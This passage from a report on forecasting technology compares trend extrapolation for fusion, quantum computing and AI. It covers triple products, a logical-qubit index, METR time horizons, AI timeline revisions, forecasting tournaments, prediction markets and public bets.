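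The last column shows that progress was slowing long before it stopped. A forecaster who fitted only the years since 1978 would have predicted 2006. Using only the last two rows would have given about 2023, which is much closer but still too early, though few people would have trusted a line through two points.

The forecast for break-even would have been worse. On Wurzel and Hsu's chart, a tokamak at about 20 thousand electronvolts needs a triple product of roughly 10²¹ for Q = 1. TFTR had reached 79 per cent of that, so the average trend put break-even about seven months away. TFTR never came close, and JET set the tokamak record for gain in 1997 with a triple product about 40 per cent lower than TFTR's. Wurzel and Hsu explain that density and confinement time can make up for each other, but temperature can't make up for either. TFTR's plasma was so hot, at 43 thousand electronvolts, that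 its triple product made it look closer to break-even than it was.

The numbers for individual machines also show why the next step was so hard. ITER's plasma should be 1.5 times as dense as TFTR's and about half as hot, so almost all of the improvement has to come from holding the heat for 3.7 seconds instead of 0.28. Heat takes longer to leak out of a larger plasma, and ITER's will have about ten times the volume of JET's. Earlier records came from a series of machines that single countries or laboratories could afford, but the next one depended on ITER, which was late.

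SPARC's designers instead chose stronger magnets, which should hold a plasma six times as dense as TFTR's for 0.77 seconds in a much smaller machine. If SPARC reached its projected peak in 2027, the date in Wurzel and Hsu's table, the triple product would have risen about eightfold in 32 years, doubling every 11 years.

Newer types of fusion machine have also improved quickly. The American company TAE Technologies raised the triple product of its C-2W machine almost sixfold between 2019 and 2021, about as fast as tokamaks improved in the 1970s. But its best value was still more than 4,000 times below the level needed for break-even, and tokamaks also improved quickly in that range before they slowed down.

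The triple product is no longer a useful measure of progress in laser fusion. In NIF's best shots, the fuel burns so vigorously that it flies apart sooner, which shortens the confinement time and lowers the triple product even as the energy gain rises. The gain went from 1.5 in December 2022 to 4.13 in April 2025, doubling about every 19 months. At that rate, it would reach 100, the gain a power plant needs, in about 2032. Extrapolating this way would repeat the mistake of 1995, because NIF's planned upgrade would fall far short of a gain of 100 and nobody is building a laser that could reach it.

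### Sevilla and Riedel's index for quantum computers

Quantum computing has no single established measure, because a machine needs both many physical qubits and low error rates. Sevilla and Riedel (2020), in *Forecasting timelines of quantum computing*, combined the two into one score, the number of "generalized logical qubits". It estimates how many logical qubits a device could support, and it allows fractions, so that researchers can score machines too small or noisy to support even one:

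N_L = N_P × [4 × log(√10 × p_P / p_L) / log(p_th / p_P) + 1]⁻²

N_P is the number of physical qubits, and p_P is the chance of an error in an operation on two of them. p_th is the error rate below which error correction starts to help, about 1 per cent. p_L is the error rate that Sevilla and Riedel require of a logical qubit, 10⁻¹⁸.

Take a chip with 105 physical qubits and an error rate of 0.3 per cent, which is close to Google's Willow chip of 2024.

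- √10 × 0.003 / 10⁻¹⁸ is about 9.5 × 10¹⁵, and its logarithm is 15.98.
- 0.01 / 0.003 is about 3.33, and its logarithm is 0.523.
- 4 × 15.98 / 0.523 + 1 is about 123.
- 105 / 123² is about 0.007.

Sevilla and Riedel set a score of 1 as the threshold for proof-of-concept fault tolerance, or computation that stays reliable despite faulty parts. The chip falls short by a factor of more than 140. They set the threshold for breaking RSA-2048 at 4,100, because published versions of Shor's attack needed about that many logical qubits.

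They estimated dates by fitting one line to the record numbers of qubits and another to the record error rates among 39 superconducting devices from 2007 to 2020. They repeated this on 1,000 random resamples of the data. The median date was early 2030 for a score of 1 and early 2050 for a score of 4,100. They estimated less than a 5 per cent chance of reaching a score of 1 before 2026, and likewise for 4,100 before 2039.

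Sevilla and Riedel called these dates optimistic because they had used only record values, ignored the tendency of larger devices to have more errors, and assumed exponential progress throughout. They also warned that the percentages did not exactly match their own beliefs. Progress looked much faster when they used only data from 2014 onwards.

The forecast for 2026 was right by its own definition, since no known superconducting chip had come near a score of 1 by the end of 2025. Yet many physicists would say Google had supplied the proof of concept in 2024. Its researchers stored one logical qubit in a grid of 3 × 3 physical qubits, then 5 × 5, then 7 × 7, each with extra qubits to check for faults. Each enlargement cut the logical error rate by a factor of about 2.1. The largest version used 101 qubits, failed in about 0.14 per cent of checking rounds, and preserved information more than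 twice as long as the best physical qubit on the chip.

Frank Wilhelm-Mauch had complained in the 2023 expert survey that this result was missing. A larger grid makes the logical qubit worse if the parts are too noisy, but once they are good enough, engineers can lower the error rate by adding more of them. Sevilla and Riedel's index hardly reflects this change. The best device of 2019 in their data scored 0.0063, and five years later the score had risen only to 0.007. The index compares every chip with a final error rate of 10⁻¹⁸, and 0.14 per cent is still far from that.

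In Google's experiment, each enlargement of the code divided the error rate by 2.1. If that trend continued, a logical qubit that fails once in a million rounds would need a 27 × 27 grid, or about 1,460 physical qubits including those that check for errors. But when Google's researchers ran a simpler code that corrects only one type of error, they found bursts of errors, about one an hour, that enlarging the code did not remove. They will have to eliminate these bursts before they can extend the trend to the error rates that long calculations need.

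### How many qubits an attack needs

Sevilla and Riedel used a fixed threshold of 4,100, but researchers kept finding ways to run the attack with fewer qubits. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking RSA-2048 would take 20 million physical qubits and eight hours. In 2025 Gidney reduced the estimate to under a million qubits and under a week. He assumed the same hardware as before, with an error rate of 0.1 per cent and connections only between neighbouring qubits. The reduction came from using arithmetic that needs well under half as many logical qubits and from packing idle logical qubits more tightly. In 2026 other researchers published designs that they said would need fewer than 100,000 physical qubits.

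Meanwhile the largest superconducting chips grew from 53 qubits in 2019 to IBM's 1,121 in 2023. The attack of 2019 needed about 380,000 times as many qubits as the largest chip of its day, while the attack of 2025 needed about 900 times as many. The chips had grown by a factor of 21 and the requirement had fallen by a factor of 20. Someone who extrapolated only the hardware would therefore have missed half the movement. (This is generous to the hardware, because IBM's large chip was noisier than its smaller ones.)

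The formula gives a rough estimate of how this changes the dates. At an error rate of 0.1 per cent, one generalized logical qubit takes about 4,000 physical ones, so a score of 4,100 corresponds to 16 million qubits, close to Gidney and Ekerå's figure. A machine with a million qubits would score only about 250, and one with 100,000 about 25. If the score grew steadily between Sevilla and Riedel's two median dates, it would pass 250 in about 2043 and 25 in about 2038, compared with 2050 for the original threshold. On their fastest path, which has a 5 per cent chance, the date would move from 2039 to about 2031.

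The fastest path looks wrong, since it required a score of 1 by early 2026. Hardware has improved more slowly than the extrapolation predicted, but the requirement has fallen much faster than expected, so the two errors partly cancel. The resulting date is close to the expert survey's implied date of about 2040, though neither method is precise enough for their agreement to add much confidence in that date.

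Some of the reduction in qubits also comes from accepting longer run times. A machine that takes most of a week would not meet the expert survey's criterion of factoring within a day. The designs of 2026 rely on codes that protect many logical qubits in one block. These codes generally need connections between distant qubits, which are hard to build on a chip, so a lower qubit count may mean harder engineering elsewhere.

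The number of physical qubits required also cannot keep falling tenfold a year. The attack still needs over a thousand logical qubits, so a design with 100,000 physical qubits already uses fewer than 100 per logical qubit. Two more tenfold reductions would leave fewer physical qubits than logical ones, which is impossible. Further large savings would require new ways to factor with fewer logical qubits. Such methods may exist, but the past trend is not evidence that they do.

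### Computing power and task length in AI

AI has the same combination of growing hardware and falling requirements. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the computing power used to train leading models grew four- to fivefold a year from 2010 to 2024. It also found that the computing power needed to reach a given level of language-model performance halved about every eight months, because researchers found better algorithms. Forecasters multiply these two gains to get the growth in "effective compute", which on these figures was roughly thirteenfold a year. Better algorithms account for about two-fifths of that growth on a logarithmic scale.

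Effective compute has grown steadily, but that trend alone can't date the arrival of high-level machine intelligence, because nobody knows how much compute would be enough. Some forecasters have based an estimate on the human brain. Because the requirement is unknown, many have turned to a measure of what AI systems can do.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and has AI models try the same tasks. For each model, it fits a curve of the success rate against the logarithm of the human time. The model's "time horizon" is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. A horizon of five hours means that the model succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person five hours, however long the model takes.

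The trend has sped up. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) reports that the horizon had historically doubled about every 210 days, but that the doubling time fell to 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) revisits a forecast from January 2026, when the leading model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of about five hours. At the long-run rate of growth, the best horizon at the end of the year would be just under 20 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who has forecast AI for years, allowed for some acceleration and gave a median of 24 hours, with a 20 per cent chance of more than about 40. (A doubling time of 135 days would have given about 39.) In February Anthropic released Opus 4.6, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours. By early March, Cotra, who had joined METR,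 thought her forecast was much too low and guessed that the best horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

The new figure was very uncertain. METR's 95 per cent range for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test had only 19 software tasks longer than eight hours and the model could solve 14 of them at least some of the time. Cotra doubted that METR's staff could make long tasks fast enough to keep up with the models. She also wondered whether the measure would still be meaningful for projects lasting weeks, since people usually split those into shorter pieces. If AI systems could do the same, a model with a horizon of 80 hours might make progress on projects of almost any length. Cotra thought this would probably not work fully, because splitting up a large project well is itself a long task.

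Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that every tenfold increase in the time a task takes people adds the same difficulty. For AI, tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult than tasks that take two minutes. A model can therefore extend its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The easy range below 30 minutes might account for part of the trend in time horizons, but the best models had passed 30 minutes by about the end of 2024, so the faster growth of 2025 came in the harder range.

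Some of the human task times behind METR's time horizons are guesses or come from very few people. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) tested the effect of these times in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation of the analysis. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at recent rates an error of that size moves a date by only five to eight months. An untested possibility is that METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people. The recorded times for those tasks would then be too short, and the true doubling time could differ from the estimate.

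The bigger doubt is whether these tasks represent the work that matters. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), used longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models did worse where success depended on judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

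Developers can train a model on millions of coding problems because a computer can check the answers, but nobody can check automatically whether a research direction was a good choice. The steep trend comes from tasks that can be checked automatically. It could extend to other work once models are good enough, or the difficulty of choosing research directions could hold AI back, as plasma confinement held back fusion.

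### The AI Futures Project's dates

The AI Futures Project has worked especially hard to turn these trends into dates, and has published its revisions. Daniel Kokotajlo founded the group after leaving OpenAI in 2024. He already had a good forecasting record. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes his 2021 scenario as a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the following four years.

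In April 2025 the group released *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a new scenario in which AI systems automate AI research during 2027 and soon become superhuman. They considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median dates were later because superhuman AI could come much later than 2027 but not much earlier.

The group has since forecast several milestones. It defines AGI as AI that matches top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. An "Automated Coder" exists when the leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. A "Superhuman AI Researcher" exists when a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. The table gives Kokotajlo's median dates. The AGI forecasts come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts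 have changed since AI 2027*, and the later ones come from the group's 2026 updates.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | AGI | 2027 |
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 |
| August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 |
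| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | During 2027 |

Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's date for AGI moved about two and a half years later, a slip rate of about 3, which is faster than fusion's dates slipped in that field's worst decade. Eli Lifland, a co-author with a strong forecasting record, moved from 2031 to 2035. Kokotajlo attributed his change to somewhat slower progress than in the scenario, while Lifland corrected errors in the group's model and then took account of early results from a new one. Newspapers reported an even larger shift because they compared the most likely year from April with a median from the new model.

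In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the scenario's measurable predictions and found that AI had progressed at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. By July they had raised the figure to about 75 per cent.

After the delays of 2025, forecast dates moved earlier in 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's date for an Automated Coder more than a year earlier, partly because METR's doubling time had shortened. By August the date was two years earlier than it had been in January, a slip rate of about −3. Critics who had treated the 2025 delays as another case of a receding date were relying on less than a year of revisions.

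The August update also shows how much such a forecast depends on guesses. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) considered the time horizon a poor basis for a date because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They preferred to extrapolate "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. In a simple version of their model, uplift minus 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

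However, the present uplift of 2 was a judgement. In an internal survey in April, Anthropic's employees had estimated their own uplift at about 4, while METR's experiment had measured between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low. The same calculation gives May 2029 if the true figure was 1.2, and spring 2030 if it was 1.04. The group also extrapolated time horizons and company revenue, and all three methods gave similar dates. The group found this somewhat encouraging, but the same few people had guessed the inputs each time.

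In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which used the company's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate and attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, even under the group's most aggressive model, Kokotajlo's, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4 per cent. If METR is right, that forecast has a Brier score of at least 0.92, close to the worst possible score of 1.

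The update's forecasters all now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. Most of the several extrapolations they tried gave dates between early 2027 and mid-2028. But the methods share much of their evidence, which comes largely from one company and from its employees' estimates of their own productivity. METR also said it would not be surprised by an overall speed-up of 1.3 to 3 times. At the low end, AI would account for a speed-up of only about 1.2 times, and there would be less to explain with the group's old model. Outsiders can't settle this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

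### When a trend held and when it broke

Forecasts based on the average rate of progress were too optimistic for fusion, whose doubling time was getting longer before 1995, and too cautious for AI, whose doubling time has been getting shorter. In both fields, using the most recent rate gave a better forecast that still erred in the same direction. If Cotra's guess of more than 100 hours is right, even the fast trend of 2025 underestimated 2026 by a factor of more than two. Changes in the rate therefore deserve at least as much attention as the rate itself.

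Trends have lasted longest when they consisted of many affordable steps. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and if one model disappoints, its developer or a competitor can soon try again. Fusion also advanced in affordable steps until the 1990s, although each took years. Once the next record required a machine that only an international project could pay for, a problem at one construction site was enough to stop progress for decades.

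AI could reach such a point if further progress needed much larger and more expensive computers. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) lists three conditions for AI progress to keep accelerating without them: more capable AI has to do more of the research work, the extra work has to speed up research even without more computing power for experiments, and the research has to produce more capable AI. Davidson thinks the doubling of speed at Anthropic rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power prevents any acceleration. He still finds it plausible that the shortage will limit acceleration later, particularly if researchers can discover some of the best algorithms only by training at larger scales.

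Fusion has no such feedback loop, so we can't use its history to estimate how long a trend lasts when the technology improves its own development. But the triple product's doubling time lengthened from one year to three well before the records ended, which suggests watching for a similar slowdown in AI. As of late 2026, METR's measurements of checkable tasks show none. METR has only begun to test research judgement, so there is no comparable trend to examine there yet.

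## Forecasting tournaments and prediction markets

In a forecasting tournament, organisers set many questions with clear deadlines, collect probabilities, and reward accurate forecasters. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract pays $1 and trades at 37 cents, the traders together put the chance at about 37 per cent. People have used both methods to forecast progress in AI, fusion and quantum computing, but almost all the forecasts that have come due are about AI.

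### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The most informative contest so far is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. In it, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions in separate online groups of superforecasters and experts. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the members argued over the questions again before revising their individual forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

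The organisers rewarded accuracy and also gave prizes for good written arguments. Nobody would wait until 2050 or 2100 for a prize, so questions about those years needed a different method. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that the organisers used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards participants for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. This encourages careful thought, but it can also reward a mistake the whole group shares.

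By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had been resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four AI results that occurred. The experts in this comparison are those who worked on AI.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 7.2% | 25% |
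| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' forecast has a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts' forecast has a score of 0.84. Both are far worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50 per cent would have scored.

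On the climate questions, by contrast, both groups overestimated progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 32 times that amount (0.32 million tonnes) and the experts 60 times (0.60 million).

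In 2022, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. This made the experts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Over all the scored questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

### What four benchmarks can show

There is only weak evidence that forecasters underestimate progress in software and overestimate it in physical plant. The pattern would be plausible, because a new AI model can raise scores on many tests at once, whereas hydrogen gets cheaper only as companies build and run the equipment.

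If the four AI results had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of 0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023, or about 3 in 100,000, that all four would happen. But the same improvements in language models raised all four results, so failing to foresee those improvements was likely to make a forecaster wrong on all four, which is closer to one large error than to four separate ones. The two climate results are also related, because hydrogen and carbon capture both need cheap electricity and cheap loans.

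The Olympiad result depended partly on luck too. Systems from Google and OpenAI solved the same five of the six problems in 2025, just enough for gold. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) notes that those five were no harder than problems AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than any it had solved. If two problems had been as hard as the sixth, no AI system would have won gold that summer, and the superforecasters' 2.3 per cent forecast would have looked excellent. Luck of this kind doesn't excuse their forecasts on the other three benchmarks, which don't depend on a single exam paper.

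### Forecasters against simple rules

The institute also compared the participants with two rules that require no judgement, one assuming that every quantity stays the same and the other that the current trend continues. Individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat either rule, although they did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. The median of all participants' forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual forecast. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend rule.

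The rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A no-change rule would have done equally well on fusion, where the forecast "no power plant next year" has been right every year so far.

Accuracy on the scored questions was also almost uncorrelated with participants' views about risks by 2100, so it helps little in choosing between their long-run AI forecasts, which differed widely. The median superforecaster expected "advanced AI" in 2060 and the median AI expert in 2046. To count as advanced AI, a single system had to pass a two-hour Turing test against hostile questioners, answer questions across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems, and learn an old Atari game quickly. At the time, the median forecasts on Metaculus, a website that combines volunteers' forecasts, were 2028 for a somewhat easier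 milestone and 2040 for a harder one.

The wording of the question affected the answers here, as it did in the surveys of AI researchers. In a follow-up questionnaire, about 26 per cent of superforecasters gave AGI at least even odds by 2070, yet about 38 per cent agreed that it would arrive within fifty years, by the end of 2072. Debate did not resolve the disagreement over dates. During the tournament, the spread of superforecasters' dates for advanced AI shrank by 38 per cent, but the spread among the AI experts, of whom there were only nine, grew by 35 per cent.

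Several of the arguments for late dates were about track records. Hadshar lists the claims that forecasts of advanced AI had a poor record, that Ray Kurzweil and others had been wrong, and that Metaculus was too optimistic about AI. People discount forecasts of AI for the same kind of reason when they cite fusion. On the four benchmarks, however, forecasters needed to adjust towards faster progress. That doesn't refute the discount for advanced AI, because few of those forecasts have been scored. The next test comes in 2030, when the institute will check whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom has affirmed that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and the AI experts 9 per cent.

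### Earlier contests on AI progress

Forecasters in a contest that opened a year earlier also underestimated AI progress in mathematics. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley computer scientist whose group had created the MATH benchmark, paid for a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind that covered four benchmarks, with a $5,000 prize pool for each. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) gives the first results. The crowd expected the best MATH score in June 2022 to be 12.7 per cent, but it was 50.3. The record was 6.9 per cent when the contest opened, so predicting no change would have been wrong by 43 points, only slightly worse than the crowd's 38.

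Yet the system that scored 50.3 per cent came out on 30 June, the day the question closed. The previous record was about 7 per cent, so the crowd's forecast would have been too high if the deadline had been one day earlier. AI progress on a benchmark can come in jumps, and whether a forecast looks too high or too low may depend on whether the deadline falls before or after a jump.

The MATH result was still a surprise. Steinhardt had also paid a well-regarded forecasting group, Samotsvety, for a separate forecast of MATH scores in 2026, and even for that year the group gave only about a 25 per cent chance of a score above 50.3. On MMLU, the crowd expected 57 per cent and the best score was about 68. Progress was slightly faster than expected in recognising actions in videos, but slower in recognising images altered to fool the system. Recognising altered images is also a software problem,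 so progress on software problems isn't always faster than forecast.

Some forecasters adjusted quickly. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts of MATH and MMLU results for June 2023. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, so his median was slightly too high for MATH and too low for MMLU. In *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023), he ranked the Metaculus crowd about level with himself, followed by the AI experts from the 2022 tournament, its superforecasters, and Hypermind's crowd. He judged them on two benchmarks, and for the tournament's participants he had to use Metaculus's newer forecasts in place of the outcome.

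The broadest of these contests was a Metaculus tournament that the foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019. By June 2023, 69 of its 111 questions had clear outcomes. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, found no overall bias, because errors in different categories cancelled out. The crowd underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and the number of research papers.

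Prieto gives a more ordinary explanation for the errors on computing power, although those errors also fit the idea that physical technology falls short of expectations. The largest came from a jump in the price of graphics chips, which he attributes to supply problems after the pandemic and demand from cryptocurrency miners. Other questions counted the power of supercomputers that hardly anyone uses for AI. The errors in the number of papers may just reflect conference deadlines.

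The crowd's average score was 0.70, on a scale where treating every answer in the allowed range as equally likely scores zero. The average for all such questions on Metaculus was 2.17. Peter Mühlbacher of Metaculus replied that the comparison was unfair because many of the AI questions had closed over a year before the answer was known, but the AI forecasts were still not good, despite the prize money.

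More recent forecasts of benchmarks have been better. In late 2024 and early 2025, a group of 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most were early in their careers, and half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, their median forecast for the research mathematics benchmark FrontierMath was 40 per cent, and the result was 40.7 per cent. They overestimated one coding benchmark by 7 points and underestimated a cybersecurity benchmark by 20.

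They did much worse on revenue, expecting a combined annualised figure of $16 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI when the actual figure was $30.4 billion. An out-of-date starting figure in the survey explains some of the gap, but not most of it. Even a crowd that expected very fast progress therefore underestimated how much customers would pay, which counts against the view that AI beats forecasts only on tests. But they also expected 2 per cent of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6 per cent did.

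Forecasters have disagreed about when AI will match them. Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* quotes the statistician Nate Silver, who expected it to take 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen, who expected one or two. By July 2026 the institute thought it had probably happened, as it reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. If the institute is right, Cowen's estimate was much closer than Silver's. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, disputed the institute's claim in *Not So Fast*, saying it had not found AI equal to superforecasters in its own work for clients, though it admitted the sample was small. It added in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the questions with known answers were mostly short-term ones with plenty of data.

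### Fusion and quantum computing on Metaculus

One fusion question has come close to resolving. In July 2020 a Metaculus user opened *When will a fusion reactor reach ignition?* (Mati_Roy, 2020). Metaculus closed it on 16 December 2022, eleven days after the NIF shot that first passed a gain of 1. It marked the outcome "Ambiguous", and nobody received a score. The crowd's median forecast was March 2024. If the shot counts, the crowd was about 15 months too pessimistic, which is rare for fusion forecasts.

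The main fusion question, Metaculus' *When will the first 100 Megawatt fusion-based electrical generation facility* (2016), is still open. In June 2025 its median was November 2041, with half of the probability between 2034 and 2055. The corresponding quantum question is Metaculus' *When will a quantum computer running Shor's algorithm (or a similar one)* (2020). It concerns the first RSA challenge number to be factored, and the smallest has only 330 bits, so the question should resolve well before anyone breaks RSA-2048. Two other questions are about when an attacker could find a 2048-bit key for under $1,000 (Metaculus' *When will it cost less than $1000 to calculate the private key*) and when an open-source system will win Olympiad gold (Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal*).

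| Question | Earlier median | Later median | Slip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion plant of 100 megawatts | December 2040 (in December 2024) | November 2041 (in June 2025) | About 2 |
| Quantum factoring of any RSA number | May 2039 (in December 2024) | January 2040 (in July 2025) | About 1.2 |
| The same | January 2040 (in July 2025) | 2034 (in November 2025) | About −15 |
| 2048-bit key for under $1,000 | July 2040 (in October 2024) | August 2045 (in December 2024) | About 30 |
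| Olympiad gold for open-source AI | July 2026 (in October 2024) | August 2026 (in August 2025) | About 0.1 |

Slip rates like 30 and −15 are not meaningful evidence about technology. The question about the $1,000 key had only about 40 forecasters, and its median moved five years in two months. Even the fusion question, with about 250 forecasters, had a median that shifted between 8 October and 25 December 2040 within a few days. Its slip rate of 2 over half a year is therefore weak evidence that the crowd had lost confidence in fusion.

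The fall in the quantum date was too large to dismiss as noise of that size. Bashir (2025), in *From 2052 to 2034*, presented it as a shift of almost twenty years and credited better error correction and growing investment. But the median had already reached 2039 by December 2024, so about 13 years of the 18-year fall came before 2025. Oddly, the rest did not immediately follow Craig Gidney's May 2025 result, which cut the number of qubits the attack needs to a twentieth. In July the crowd's date was slightly later than it had been in January, and it moved to 2034 only in the following months.

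The crowd's fusion dates also contradict one another. Next to Mati_Roy's question, Metaculus listed a median of October 2043 for wall-plug gain, the point at which a machine releases more fusion energy than it draws in electricity. A working power plant must first reach wall-plug gain, but the crowd expected a plant two years earlier. Only 32 people had answered the question about gain.

Metaculus forecasters don't assume that advanced AI would quickly solve fusion. In *By five years after AGI, will nuclear fusion provide >10%* (2024), they gave only a 12 per cent chance that fusion would supply over a tenth of the world's energy within five years of AGI.

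### Thin trading and distant dates

Markets should do better than volunteers because anyone who spots a wrong price can profit by correcting it. This works when the event is near and trading is heavy. Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* (2026) reports that traders put the chance of 2026 being the hottest year on record at 34 per cent on Polymarket and 32 per cent on Kalshi. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather's projection was 28 per cent.

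Kalshi also has contracts on when a useful quantum computer will be developed. According to Solflare's *When will the first useful quantum computer be developed?*, prices in June 2026 implied a 7 per cent chance before 2027, 37 per cent before 2030, 57 per cent before 2035 and 68 per cent before 2040. CoinRithm's *When will the first useful quantum computer be developed?* (2025) showed no trades in a day and about $174 available. A trader certain that no such machine would exist by the end of 2026 could have bet the $174 against it and made about $11. That profit would give few people a reason to research the question, so the 7 per cent could easily have been several times too high.

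For the later contracts, the waiting time is a bigger obstacle. Suppose a trader knows the true chance of a useful machine before 2040 is 80 per cent. The contract costs 68 cents and pays 80 cents on average, but only after thirteen and a half years. If the exchange pays no interest on the stake, the expected return is about 1.2 per cent a year. An ordinary savings account has often paid more, so the trader will not buy the contract to correct its price.

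A contract's terms can also differ from the event that forecasters care about. Kalshi's contract pays out if a quantum computer either breaks RSA-2048 or accurately simulates one of two biological molecules, so its price is not the probability of broken encryption. Accrue's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2025?* describes a Polymarket contract with $1 million of trading that depended on the decisions of two prize bodies, neither of which was the Olympiad. Someone who correctly predicted the results from Google and OpenAI could still have lost money on it. Computational Complexity (2026), a computer science blog, recalls a 2006 market on a North Korean missile test that paid nothing because the US Department of Defense never confirmed that the missile had left North Korean airspace. The blogger would like a market on factoring RSA numbers, where anyone can check the answer, and would bet against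 the quantum computers.

Manifold, where people mostly trade with play money, has the widest choice of questions, but they often have very few traders. Its market *Will we get fusion reactors before 2040?* puts the arrival of fusion reactors that break even on electricity in 2036, with a 56 per cent chance that AGI comes first. In *Which arrives first*, seven traders gave a 74 per cent chance that AI would produce top-quality mathematics papers on its own before a quantum computer broke RSA-2048, and a 15 per cent chance of the reverse.

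### Public bets

People who bet against each other have to agree on what would settle the bet, and both have something to lose. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* describes a disagreement, recorded in early 2022, between the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky about whether AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Christiano put the chance at 8 per cent and Yudkowsky at more than 16 per cent. They staked one "bit" of credit, because one bit corresponds to doubling a probability, here from 8 to 16 per cent.

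Yudkowsky won in July 2025. His forecast was closer, but a forecast of 16 per cent would still have had a Brier score of 0.71. By then, the price in Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* had risen in jumps of up to 30 points on news such as a silver-medal result from Google DeepMind and OpenAI's first reasoning model. A related Manifold market on the 2025 contest, *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO)*, at one point stood at 52 per cent with 216 traders, far above the superforecasters' 2.3 per cent but still close to even odds.

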